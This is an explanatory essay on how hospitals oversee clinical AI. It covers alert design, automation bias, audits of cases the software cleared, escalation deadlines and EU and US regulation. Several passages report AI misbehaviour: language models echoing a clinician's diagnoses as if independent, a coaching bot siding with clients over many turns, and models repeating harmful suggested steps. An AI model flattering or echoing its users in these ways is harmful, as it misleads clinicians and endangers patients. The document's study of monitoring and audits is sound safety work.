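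Suppose a 71-year-old woman had bowel surgery two days ago. A poor message about her might read: "Sepsis alert. Risk 0.82 (high). Main factors: breathing rate, temperature, age. Acknowledge?" This explains the prediction, but the nurse can't tell what has changed or what to do next, and the only action it offers is to close the message.

A better message follows SBAR (situation, background, assessment, recommendation), a format that clinicians use when they hand over a patient:

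| Part | Message |
|---|---|
| Situation | Woman, 71, ward 4, bed 12. Blood pressure 88/50 at 14:05, down from 124/70 at 10:00 and below the ward's red-flag limit. Please see her by 14:20. |
| Background | Bowel surgery two days ago. Takes a beta blocker, which can keep the heart rate down. Allergic to penicillin. |
| Assessment | Possible sepsis. For: temperature 38.4 °C, breathing rate 24, new confusion at 13:30. Against: heart rate 88, wound clean this morning. Missing: no lactate result; last white cell count 26 hours old. Bleeding could also explain the low pressure. |
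| Recommendation | Repeat the blood pressure, call the ward doctor, and send lactate and a blood count. If the new reading is normal, record it and ask the doctor whether to close the alert. If nobody accepts by 14:10, the alert goes to the on-call surgeon. |

The heart rate of 88 would look reassuring without the line about the beta blocker. The assessment also mentions bleeding, because a nurse who reads only "sepsis" may not look for it.

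SBAR was made for conversation, where the listener can ask questions. The reader of a written alert can't, so the missing facts and the deadline have to be in the text, which makes it long. This alert would take about half a minute to read. If only 4% of alerts are correct, as in one evaluation of Epic's second sepsis model, staff would spend about 12 minutes reading for every correct alert. It may be better to send the full text only for the most urgent alerts and show just the first line of the others, with the rest available on request.

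### What each reviewer already knows

The right content also depends on what the reviewer can see without the message. The following would be a reasonable starting point for three kinds of reviewer:

| | Radiologist | Ward nurse | Doctor approving chatbot advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already has | The image and earlier ones | The patient | Only the conversation |
| Needs from the message | Why the scan moved up the list, the clinical question, and what the software can't assess | Which reading changed, what to check now and whom to call | The patient's own words, any unanswered questions, the proposed advice and a telephone number |
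| Can do | Report at once, ring the referring doctor, ask for another image, or return the scan to its usual place | Repeat the reading, start the ward's protocol, or call a doctor | Send, change or withhold the advice, ring the patient, or call an ambulance |

The doctor approving chatbot advice has the least independent evidence. A radiologist can check a marked area by looking at it, and a nurse can retake a blood pressure reading, but this doctor may have only the chatbot's summary. If the summary omits chest tightness that the patient mentioned in passing, the doctor has no reason to suspect it. The screen should therefore show the patient's own messages beside the summary. The first line should state how urgent the case is, because more than a quarter of the clinicians surveyed in the AMIE study had no chance to read the material before the appointment.

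### Do explanations expose a wrong prediction?

Regulators have encouraged developers to explain their models' outputs, partly so that clinicians can catch errors. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether explanations help in this way, with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. They read short accounts of patients with acute respiratory failure, each with a chest X-ray, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were as causes.

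Each participant saw two cases without AI, three with predictions from a standard model, and three with predictions from a deliberately biased one. Half of the participants also saw heatmaps that explained the predictions by showing which parts of the X-ray the model had used. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, one biased model gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over, and its heatmap highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density.

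| What participants saw | Change from the 73.0% accuracy without AI |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 percentage points |
| Standard model with heatmap | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 |
| Biased model with heatmap | −9.1 |

The heatmaps recovered about 2.3 of the accuracy points lost to the biased model (confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). Even a 7.2-point gain would leave participants less accurate than they were without AI. A heatmap shows which parts of an image influenced the model's prediction, but the clinician still has to infer that highlighted bones mean the prediction is based on age.

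Heatmaps add little to reviewers' accuracy when they already have good AI predictions. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons who read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with AI predictions, and to 88.5% when they also saw heatmaps of the areas that had influenced the model. The second increase was not significant.

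Language models can explain themselves in words, and this looks more promising. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 American radiologists 20 published cases with images. A control group worked without AI, and the others saw GPT-4's output in one of three formats:

| Format | Average length | GPT-4's diagnosis correct | Radiologists' gain over control, in percentage points (95% CI) | Radiologists who followed GPT-4 when its diagnosis and explanation were both wrong |
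|---|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, little or no explanation | 63 words | 75% | 5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | 30.6% |
| List of five, each with a short reason | 209 words | 65% (first on the list) | 2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | 80.0% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 189 words | 80% | 12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) | 30.4% |

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps radiologists spot errors. The last column doesn't support this very well, because radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong advice as often as those who saw almost none. Some of the step-by-step format's advantage probably came from GPT-4 being right more often when it wrote out its steps. When the researchers kept only the cases in which all three formats were equally right or equally wrong, the step-by-step format had no significant advantage. The advantage remained in another analysis that adjusted for whether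 GPT-4 was correct, so it is still unclear whether the format itself helps.

The evidence against lists is stronger. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses looks complete, so the reader stops thinking of others. In the SBAR example, presenting bleeding as one other possibility would therefore be better than printing a ranked list. Giving the reasoning as well as the diagnosis also adds about half a minute of reading per case at an ordinary speed.

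### When reviewers follow wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine against better evidence. Sánchez reviews an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% correctly when it was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. Real screening software is wrong far less often and no patient depended on these readings, so the size of the effect may be different in a clinic.

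Training in AI literacy may not stop physicians from being misled by a model's errors. Sánchez describes a randomised trial of 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. Physicians who could consult a language model with serious errors planted in three of its six answers reasoned less accurately than those who could consult the unaltered model. Because every physician had taken the course, the trial can't show whether the training helped.

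In another experiment that Sánchez cites, the same wrong advice harmed physicians' accuracy about equally whether it was labelled as coming from an AI system or a human expert. How hard the advice is to check seems to matter more than its labelled source. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to an algorithm more often when its output is harder to verify.

Evidence from real clinics is mixed. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, cite one deployment in which 67 of 115 actively harmful AI recommendations ended up in the final clinical record. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial in routine care, a classifier could hardly distinguish the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's help from the notes of those who did not. That is good evidence against wholesale copying, but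 such a test would not detect a few copied errors among many ordinary notes.

Physicians can also ignore correct advice. In a trial of GPT-4 that Sánchez describes, 50 physicians worked through written cases and scored a median of 76% with the model and 74% without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that physicians averaged 519 seconds per case with GPT-4 and 565 without, a difference that was not significant.

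### AI alone against AI with a physician

If physicians accept wrong advice and reject correct advice, their review could make a good AI system worse. Epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), a synopsis published on 18 August, reports this argument from *JAMA*. The *JAMA* article is a perspective essay, not a trial, and draws on articles about AI in medicine published since January 2024. It groups the evidence under five tasks: taking a history, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing according to guidelines, and managing chronic disease.

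Medical Economics names the four authors as Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla. Epocrates notes that one of them runs an AI clinic company and another has invested in that company and in OpenAI.

The essay's most general evidence is a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which people worked with AI. Working together improved results when people were better than the model and worsened them when the model was better. The medical evidence includes the GPT-4 trial above and a comparison in which OpenAI's o3 ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases. Internal medicine physicians did so in 15.9% of the subset they were given. In 159 simulated consultations, AMIE prescribed appropriate treatment in 90% of cases and primary care physicians in 37%. The essay makes an exception for radiology, where AI alone has not reliably beaten physicians.

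*Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an essay on the website of Vinod Khosla's investment firm, Khosla Ventures, opens with the conclusion that physicians who supervise AI to correct its errors are likely to worsen its performance. The essay's writers expect autonomous AI to be ready for some medical workflows, perhaps many, by 2030, according to Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026).

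Even if the averages are right, they don't show whether a system should escalate its doubtful cases. Suppose a model is sure about 80% of cases and gets all of them right, but gets only 60% of the rest right, for an overall accuracy of 92%. If a clinician took over the doubtful cases and got 76% of them right, overall accuracy would rise to 95.2%, even if the model were much better than the clinician on average. If the clinician got only 50% right, it would fall to 90%. As with learned deferral, the result depends on how well the model and the clinician each do on the cases handed over, which a comparison across all cases can't isolate.

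Another objection is that many of the studies scored separate tasks, often with simulated patients, as Ranji points out in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD, on "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians"*. He cites a randomised trial in Kenyan primary care clinics in which AI support improved the documentation of diagnoses and treatment plans but did not change how often treatment failed. The trial shows that better performance on a task need not improve patients' outcomes, although it tested clinicians with AI and so provides little evidence about AI alone.

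The results of physicians and AI working together also vary. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a later randomised trial in which GPT-4 modestly improved physicians' performance on patient care tasks. John Whyte, the American Medical Association's chief executive, told Axios that physicians have to stay in the loop, and asked whether anyone with chest pain would want treatment from a language model. His question is about what patients want, which is a fair consideration but separate from accuracy.

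### What to show first, and what to hide

Several changes to the screen might reduce undue influence, and they can work against each other.

One option is to have clinicians record their own view before they see the system's. Conti, Capetti and colleagues (2026), in *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*, report that radiologists in the MASAI trial read each mammogram first without the software's marks and then with them. Showing the marks second is therefore compatible with the extra cancers found in the trial, but the trial had no group that saw the marks first.

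In *ChatGPT Influence on Medical Decision-Making, Bias, and Equity*, Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2023) had 50 physicians answer questions about a patient with chest pain, then reconsider their answers after advice from GPT-4. The full report, *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, explains that the physicians were randomly assigned a video in which the patient was either a white man or a Black woman. Every physician answered before seeing the advice, so the trial can measure how much the advice changes their answers, but not whether answering first protects their judgment.

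Recording a view before seeing a suggestion could also reduce accuracy. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which suggestions improved diagnosis when they came before physicians had formed a hypothesis, but did very little afterwards. Physicians who have already formed a view would presumably resist correct advice as well as wrong advice. The step also takes time. Norwegian radiologists average 41 seconds per mammogram, so taking ten seconds to record a first opinion would add about a quarter to the reading time.

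A second design hides the proposed diagnosis and shows only the evidence, much as Qiu and colleagues' method masks the diagnosis before the model scores the evidence. This suits a second opinion that can wait, but not the patient with a blood pressure of 88/50, whose nurse needs to know at once what the danger might be. The reviewer may still guess the hidden diagnosis, since fever, confusion and low blood pressure together suggest sepsis.

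Linking each claim to its source makes advice easier to check, and this has a measured effect on time. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes Scout, a tool at Duke University's hospitals that is unrelated to the Chinese SCOUT system. Scout answers questions about a patient's record and attaches a citation to every claim. Clicking on the citation opens the original note or result. Scout doesn't diagnose or recommend treatment.

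In a randomised crossover trial across seven specialties, Scout cut the time to complete a task by 37.6%, and any loss of accuracy compared with ordinary searching was within the allowed margin. The time saving is for the whole tool, so the citations themselves may have saved or added time. A manual check of 187 claims found none that were invented, but the true rate could still be as high as about 1.6%. In wider use, half of the answers took longer than 40 seconds and a tenth took more than two and a half minutes, which would be slow for an emergency. Reviewers also can't tell from citations what an answer left out. A summary for the surgical patient could link every claim to the right source and still omit the beta blocker.

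The last design is to suppress a prediction that is likely to be wrong, as COMPOSER does for unfamiliar patients. Jabbour and colleagues' figures give a rough idea of when this is worthwhile. If b is the chance that a prediction is biased, showing it changes the clinician's accuracy by an average of

2.9 × (1 − b) − 11.3 × b

percentage points. This is negative once b exceeds about 20%, or about 33% if the clinician also gets a heatmap. Beyond that point, the clinician does better with no prediction. The difficulty is knowing b. A model that calls pneumonia in everyone over 80 may do so confidently and on every run, so the uncertainty signals described earlier wouldn't expose it. A hospital would have to find the fault by comparing its errors across age groups, and could then suppress the predictions for older patients.

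When software withholds a prediction or has not assessed an image, the screen should say so, because a reader may take a blank space to mean that the software found nothing wrong. Sánchez describes a small eye-tracking study in which ten British screening readers interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI. On the cancers that the software missed, their median sensitivity was 71% without the software and 39% with it. Readers apparently took the absence of a mark as reassurance.

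### When the clinician misleads the model

Clinicians can also influence the AI. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, tested 21 configurations of eight language models on 61 published hospital cases. Each model first analyzed a case alone. It then received the same case with a clinician's list of diagnoses and proposed next steps, along with an instruction to do its own analysis. One version of the list included the right diagnosis, while the other left it out and proposed some steps that could have harmed the patient.

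With the good list, the models' answers included the right diagnosis 20.4 percentage points more often. Part of this gain was probably copying, since the answer was on the list. With the bad list, their answers included the right diagnosis 5.4 points less often on average. GPT-4o was the worst affected, with a drop of 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro hardly changed. Several of these models have since been replaced, but the variation between them suggests that a hospital should test how a bad list affects whichever model it buys.

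The models also repeated dangerous suggestions. Physicians had graded each harmful step by how badly it could hurt the patient. The models repeated 41.0% of the steps graded severe and 32.1% of those that could cause death. Lopez and colleagues then ran each case 20 times and kept only the steps that recurred in more than half of the runs. This reduced the figures to 9.7% and 5.3%, but it needs 20 times the computing and may discard a good suggestion that the model makes only occasionally. A remedy that needs less computing is to tell the model that the clinician is unsure. In three of the models, this recovered the accuracy lost to bad lists and kept the benefit of good ones.

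If a service records the clinician's view first and passes it to the model, the model may return that view as though it were an independent opinion. In Lopez and colleagues' simulations, the share of answers with at least three diagnoses in common with the clinician rose from 65.8% to 93.5% once the model had seen a good list from the clinician. A doctor who took that agreement as confirmation would mostly be seeing the clinician's own view repeated. The software should therefore record the model's answer before passing on the clinician's opinion, and the screen should show that earlier answer too.

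### Whether a corrected error stays corrected

An AI agent that follows a patient for days can carry a mistake into its next decision even after a reviewer has rejected it. Reviewers usually assume that rejecting an error is enough, which may be true of a single X-ray reading. Chen and colleagues tested whether mistakes carry over by replaying 300 cases, most from real heart patients, one stage at a time. An AI system saw only the evidence available at each stage and proposed tests, treatment and where the patient should go next.

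Wherever a system made its first error that someone could act on, the researchers split the case into branches. In one branch the system received only an instruction to reject the decision and reconsider. In another it received a structured correction, which stated the problem, the right action and the clinical reason. Physicians rated the results for 150 of these errors:

| Outcome | Rejection alone | Structured correction |
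|---|---|---|
| Original error resolved | 24.8% | 73.6% |
| Recovery that was clinically defensible | 15.0% | 56.0% |
| New potentially unsafe element | 19.7% | 30.2% |

After a bare rejection, the error persisted about three times in four. A "reject" button without a space for the reason therefore provides poor oversight of this kind of system, even though it is quicker to use. But about a quarter of errors also persisted after a full correction, and new risks were more common after a correction than after a rejection. The replay may account for some of these, because if a correction called for a test that the patient never had, there was no result to guide the next decision.

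The screen also has to show more than the system's conclusion. Among the replayed cases from a Chinese teaching hospital that ended in an acceptable final diagnosis, 55.2% included at least one decision that could have caused moderate or severe harm. Most of these decisions left out urgent treatment or reached a conclusion too early. A reviewer who saw only the final diagnosis would have approved all of these cases. For an agent that acts over several days, each review should list what the agent has ordered, what it has left undone and what it plans next. Chen and colleagues looked for new risks over the two stages after a correction, so a hospital could reasonably have a person check at least the next two decisions before letting the agent carry on.

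## Checking the cases that were never escalated

Reviewers can correct an AI system's mistakes in the cases they see, but when the system wrongly clears a case, nobody learns of the mistake unless the patient comes back ill or someone looks at the case again. A hospital that checks only escalated cases therefore leaves these misses unlabelled and overestimates the system's accuracy.

The software in the first worked example flagged 90 of the 100 serious cases among 10,000 and cleared the other 10. If clinicians review only the flagged cases, the hospital will know of only those 90 serious cases and calculate a sensitivity of 100% instead of the true 90%, an overestimate caused by verification bias. If two of the ten missed patients return with complications, the calculated sensitivity falls only to 90/92, or 98%.

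The bias can also make a harmful change look like an improvement. If the supplier adjusted the software so that it flagged only 60 of the serious cases, recorded sensitivity could stay at 100%, and staff would welcome the drop in false alarms. Retraining can make the problem worse if developers label every cleared case as harmless, because the next version then learns to clear similar patients.

### How many cleared cases to audit

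The most direct remedy is to have clinicians reread a random sample of the cleared cases. If a share p of all cleared cases are serious, the chance that n random audits find none of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives

p ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After n audits without a miss, the hospital can therefore be 95% confident that the miss rate is below roughly 3/n. Showing a rate below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 clean audits. If the audit turns up one miss, the same claim needs about 4,750 cases, and with two misses it needs about 6,300.

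At five minutes each, 3,000 audits take 250 hours, compared with 90 hours to review all 1,080 flags in the example. A hospital that handles 10,000 cases a month could spread the audits over a year. It would then reread about 3% of cleared cases and add a little under a quarter to its review time. A smaller hospital would need just as many audits to get the same bound, because the bound depends on the number of cases audited and not on the percentage.

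Requiring an audit to find no misses can also fail a system that meets the standard. A system that misses 1 in 2,000, half the permitted rate, would pass an audit of 3,000 cases only 22% of the time. A smaller audit leaves the sensitivity uncertain. If the hospital rereads 1,000 of the 8,920 cleared cases and finds one miss, its best estimate is nine misses in total and a sensitivity of 91%, but the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity runs from about 64% to nearly 100%.

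These figures assume that auditors recognise every serious case. If they recognise only 90%, the hospital needs about 3,300 clean audits instead of 3,000. Auditors may do worse, since they are looking for something very rare in cases that software has already classified as harmless. Mixing the audit cases and a few known serious cases into the ordinary review queue, all unmarked, would help. The known cases would show how many serious cases the auditors catch.

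### Other ways to find misses

Misses are often more common just below the review threshold, so auditing more heavily there finds more of them. Suppose 920 of the 8,920 cleared cases scored just below the threshold and include seven of the ten misses. Auditing 460 of those and 500 of the rest would find 3.7 misses on average, while auditing 960 cases at random would find 1.1. To estimate the overall rate, the hospital has to weight the results, counting each miss near the threshold as two and each miss elsewhere as 16. Without this weighting, it would report a miss rate of about 0.4% when the true rate is about 0.1%.

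This method is poor at finding confident errors, which lie far from the threshold. Even if the 500 audits of low-scoring cases found nothing, the other 8,000 cases could still contain up to 48 misses. A hospital that audited only cases near the threshold would learn nothing about these misses.

Linking cleared cases to later outcomes can cover every cleared patient and takes little clinical time. The hospital matches its list of cleared patients against later admissions, diagnoses and deaths. When a match looks suspicious, someone rereads the original case, because the disease may have begun after the software cleared the patient. Linkage can be slow, as in MASAI, which counted interval cancers over about two years. It also misses the outcomes of patients who go to another hospital, unless a regional or national registry covers both hospitals.

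Before release, a hospital can run the software silently. COMPOSER's language-model version was tested this way, with its alerts hidden from staff. Every patient still gets ordinary care, so the hospital can compare the usual human decision with what the software would have done. If the software clears 89% of cases, the hospital would need about 3,400 patients to get 3,000 cleared cases. Where a clinician reads every case anyway, this adds little reading time. But the clinicians may miss the same subtle cases as the software, and the hospital can't learn from a silent run how they will behave once they see its output. The result also goes out of date when the patients, the equipment or the model change, so a random audit has to continue after release.

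### The precedent of cervical slides

American laboratories have long had to audit negative results by law. Federal rules require them to re-examine at least 10% of the cervical cases their screeners call negative, before reporting the results. The sample must include randomly chosen cases and some from women at higher risk of cervical cancer. Federal inspection guidance adds that screeners should not know in advance which slides the laboratory will choose. When a woman turns out to have cancer or a high-grade lesion, the laboratory must also re-examine any negative slides it still has from her previous five years.

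Laboratories have adapted the sample as testing has changed. CAP Today reports that, under an accreditation checklist, the 10% should now include negative slides from women whose first screening test was positive for HPV, the virus that causes most cervical cancers. This uses the HPV result to sample more heavily from higher-risk cases.

A 10% audit directly catches few missed cases. If a laboratory has ten misses, the audit will find one on average and none about 35% of the time. The main benefit is that the laboratory learns how often its screeners miss disease, and screeners know someone may check any slide. The audit also uses scarce capacity, because re-examined slides count towards the reviewer's daily limit. An AI service could copy most of this design, but it should fix the number of audits as well as the percentage. A laboratory with 5,000 negative cases a year would re-examine 500,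 and finding no misses would only show that the miss rate is below 0.6%.

### Oversight of 350,000 coaching conversations

*Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (Scult, Havlik and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed recent account of auditing a patient-facing system. Grow Therapy, an American company with a network of more than 25,000 clinicians, offers clients an AI coach to use between therapy sessions. Over ten months the coach handled 352,649 conversations, far too many for clinicians to read.

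A second language model checks each client message for signs of danger, such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis or violence at home. If it finds a serious concern, the system pauses the conversation, shows crisis resources and notifies the client's therapist, who decides whether to restore access. Another model later scores every conversation for quality and safety. Clinicians then read a subset, starting with safety events. They sample low-scoring and unusually long conversations at higher rates, and include a random sample of unflagged ones for comparison. The random sample is the most relevant to missed escalations because it is the only part not selected for signs of a problem.

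Scult and colleagues describe two problems that clinicians found. The safety model was unnecessarily sending people with panic-like symptoms to crisis resources, so the company recalibrated its thresholds. The coach was also siding with clients in their conflicts with other people instead of helping them reflect. The reviewers traced this partly to how much earlier conversation the model was given, which led it to adopt the client's view over many turns, so the company shortened that history. Later evaluations reportedly confirmed that both changes worked and that the new thresholds still detected real concerns, but the paper gives no figures for these results.

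Clinicians confirmed low quality about four times as often in flagged conversations as in unflagged ones. The share of all problems that the flags capture also depends on how many conversations the model flags. If it flags a share f, it captures 4f / (1 + 3f) of the problems. Flagging 5% of conversations would therefore capture about 17% of the problems, and capturing half would require flagging 20%. Scult and colleagues conclude that the flags capture a substantial share, but the paper reports neither the share flagged nor the number of conversations that clinicians read.

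The paper also gives no count of missed crises. One of the two changes reduced escalations, as feedback tends to do when false alarms are easier to see than misses. Because crises are rare, the random sample guards against this only if it is large enough. Three of the five authors work for Grow Therapy, one advises it and the other is doing research with it. The paper is good evidence that a company can run such a process and use it to find faults, but weak evidence that the process catches most of the dangerous faults.

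### Two proposals for learning from errors

Once a hospital finds a missed case, it needs to work out why it was missed. *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (Mui, Sittig and colleagues, 2026) proposes a version of the conferences in which surgeons discuss deaths and complications without assigning blame. Staff would report what the AI system received, what it produced, what a safe output would have been and what happened to the patient. An investigator would add the model version and the logs. A panel would then classify the event by its trigger, the mechanism of the failure, the effect on care and the corrective action, and make someone responsible for completing that action by a deadline.

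In one example, a doctor asks a language model about refilling methotrexate for a woman with rheumatoid arthritis. Patients with this condition usually take the drug weekly, and taking it daily can be fatal. Her records don't include a schedule, her pill bottle is labeled for daily use, and the model recommends a daily refill. Telling the doctor to be more careful would do little to protect the next patient. The proposed correction is a fixed check on how often the patient takes methotrexate, with a pharmacist reviewing high-risk refills.

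This process is still a proposal. Mui and colleagues tried it on five test cases put to commercial language models, and two reviewers agreed on all 20 classifications. The reviewers' initials match those of two of the paper's four authors, so the result doesn't show that outsiders would agree. The process also starts only when somebody notices an error, which is the step that fails for cleared cases. It would work best if every miss found by the random audit went to the panel automatically.

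The second proposal is for language models that a hospital uses for many tasks. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (Kellogg, Ye and colleagues, 2025) suggests monitoring shared capabilities, such as summarising, across all the tasks that rely on them. In its hypothetical example, a hospital uses one model to write discharge summaries, visit notes and patient instructions. Each task shows only a few omissions, but looking at them together reveals that the model leaves things out when its input is too long.

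Pooling results across tasks can reveal a problem that is hard to see in any one task. Suppose one omission per 1,000 documents is normal, and each of the three tasks has three omissions in 1,000 documents. A single task would have three or more by chance about 8% of the time, so its result alone would not cause alarm. The three tasks together would have nine or more in 3,000 by chance only about 0.4% of the time. Pooling helps only if the omissions have a common cause across tasks, and it could hide a serious fault in one task behind good results in the others.

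Kellogg and colleagues have not tested the approach in a hospital, and they expect that very high-risk uses will still need their own monitoring. They also recommend that software screen all outputs and that people review the ones it flags. Unless people also review a random sample of unflagged outputs, they would miss the errors that the software fails to flag, just as they miss errors in cases that are never escalated.

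### When to tighten the threshold or stop

A hospital should decide before release how many misses it will tolerate, because afterwards there will always be a reason to wait for more data. Suppose the limit is 1 miss per 1,000 cleared cases and the hospital audits 3,000 a year. It could send more cases to review after four misses, and stop automatic clearance after seven:

| True miss rate | Chance of four or more misses | Chance of seven or more misses |
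|---|---|---|
| Half the limit | 7% | 0.1% |
| At the limit | 35% | 3% |
| Twice the limit | 85% | 39% |

The first response should come early, because the hospital can easily reverse it and a system with a miss rate twice the limit has a good chance of not triggering the second. The hospital should also act as soon as the number of misses reaches the trigger for either response, since four misses in the first 500 audits are far more worrying than four in 3,000.

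Some events justify action on their own. Two misses with the same cause, such as a particular implant or rare disease, are a reason to send all similar patients to a clinician. A new model version or scanner is a reason to return to silent running. Kellogg and colleagues warn that a hospital may not always know when a supplier has updated a language model, so the contract should require notice of updates. If logging fails, the hospital can no longer audit the system and should stop clearing cases until logging works again.

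Both responses need reviewers, so managers have to check the queue first and add staff if it is already long. In the running example, stopping the software would raise the number of cases people must read from 1,080 to 10,000. A hospital that has let its reading capacity shrink may be unable to stop using the software. Kellogg and colleagues suggest requiring clinicians to practise important tasks regularly without AI, which would preserve their skills but not the number of staff.

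### Who must answer, and by when

A patient whose escalation goes unanswered is no better protected than one the software missed. If the software flags 90 of 100 serious cases and clinicians respond in time to 90% of those, 81 of the 100 patients get a timely response. The hospital should report that figure alongside the software's sensitivity, because a supplier's accuracy tests do not include it.

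Each kind of escalation needs a person on duty, a deadline for accepting the case and a next step if the deadline passes. The deadlines below are illustrations, which each service would have to set for itself:

| Escalation | Who answers | Accept within | If nobody accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red flag in a ward patient | Nurse in charge | 5 minutes | The system calls the on-call doctor, then the emergency team |
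| Emergency symptom in a chatbot conversation | Clinician on duty for the service | 2 minutes | The patient, already told to call an ambulance, gets a call from a backup clinician |
| Scan with a suspected emergency | Duty radiologist | 15 minutes | The system calls a second radiologist, then the head of department |
| Doubtful case with no danger sign | Named reviewer for that day | One working day | A backup reviewer takes it |

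The hospital should never treat a case as cleared because a deadline has passed, and it should count every missed deadline as a safety event. Scult and colleagues give no deadline for the coaching service's therapist to answer an alert. A therapist who is asleep or on holiday might not see the alert for hours, and meanwhile the client has a helpline number but no coach.

Someone also has to be responsible for the threshold for clearing cases, the audit and the decision to stop clearing them, and that person should not work for the supplier. Mui and colleagues likewise want the review panel to be independent of the people who develop or sell the system.

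### What the law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it malfunctions, stay alert to automation bias, override its output and stop it. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems, including hospitals, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Neither article requires a person to review every case, but a supplier that wants to clear scans without a human reader would still have to show that someone can oversee the process.

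These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. Article 113 of the original *EU AI Act* set a start date of 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July, postponed that date to 2 August 2028. For a separate list of sensitive uses, which includes emergency patient triage, the duties start on 2 December 2027. A model on sale before its deadline can generally stay on the market without meeting them until its design changes significantly, so the duties may not apply to some triage software for years.

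The duties for devices are also not yet final. By August 2027, the European Commission has to specify where existing product law already gives equal protection, and it may then limit the AI Act's requirements, including Article 14. It cannot limit the hospital's duty under Article 26 in this way. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026) describes a further proposal to make medical device law, which already applies, the main framework for these products.

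In the United States, the main question is whether software counts as a medical device. The FDA's non-binding guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), explains four conditions that exempt software from device regulation. The software must not analyse medical images, test signals or continuous readings. It must work from ordinary medical information, such as symptoms and single test results. It must support a health professional's judgement without replacing it. The professional must also be able to independently review the basis for each recommendation.

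Most systems that route urgent cases fail at least one condition. Imaging triage software fails the first condition and has had its own device class since 2018. The FDA also says that software for urgent decisions fails the fourth, because a professional is unlikely to have time to review its reasoning and automation bias increases under time pressure. A program that estimates a patient's long-term risk of heart disease may therefore be exempt, while one that predicts a heart attack within 24 hours is a device. Software that advises patients directly also meets the definition of a device, although the FDA chooses not to enforce its device rules for some such software.

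The fourth condition concerns what the software makes possible. It doesn't require anyone to check whether clinicians have time to review the recommendations or whether they review them. The guidance also lets hospitals decide who answers an alert and how soon.

### Responsibility without the means to oversee

Toro-Tobon and colleagues share the concern that clinicians become a "liability sink". They argue that keeping a "clinician in the loop", an idea borrowed from engineering, lets suppliers introduce systems quickly while moving responsibility for safety from developers to doctors. HIFA's *Who's really in the loop?* (2026) summarises a similar argument by Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues in *The Lancet* that time pressure and automation bias often reduce oversight to cursory approval.

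One reply is that oversight can work if the institution provides for it. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* describes a commentary in which Davy van de Sande, Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos and Michel van Genderen argue that clinicians need knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge them and a practical way to intervene. According to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026), the legal scholar Nicholson Price wants hospitals to give clinicians clear, limited roles, with training and support, for as long as they remain in the loop. In the longer term, he wants regulators to evaluate medical AI as a tool that can work without constant oversight, partly because poorly funded clinics have the least time to provide it.

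The two sides disagree less than they seem to, since critics mostly object that hospitals don't meet these conditions. Some of the conditions are easy to check. The flags in the running example need 90 hours of review, so a hospital that gives its reviewers 45 hours has not met the time condition, regardless of its policy. A clinician who can't reach the patient, or whose objection the software doesn't record, has no practical way to intervene.

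A radiologist who never saw a scan because the software cleared it had no chance to correct the error, so it would be unfair to blame them for the miss merely because a policy names them as overseer. The people who built the system, chose its threshold and decided how many cleared cases to audit could have prevented the miss, and legal and contractual responsibility should rest with them. Clinicians who carry out the audit also need protection from blame, because a 3% sample leaves 97% of cleared cases unread by design.
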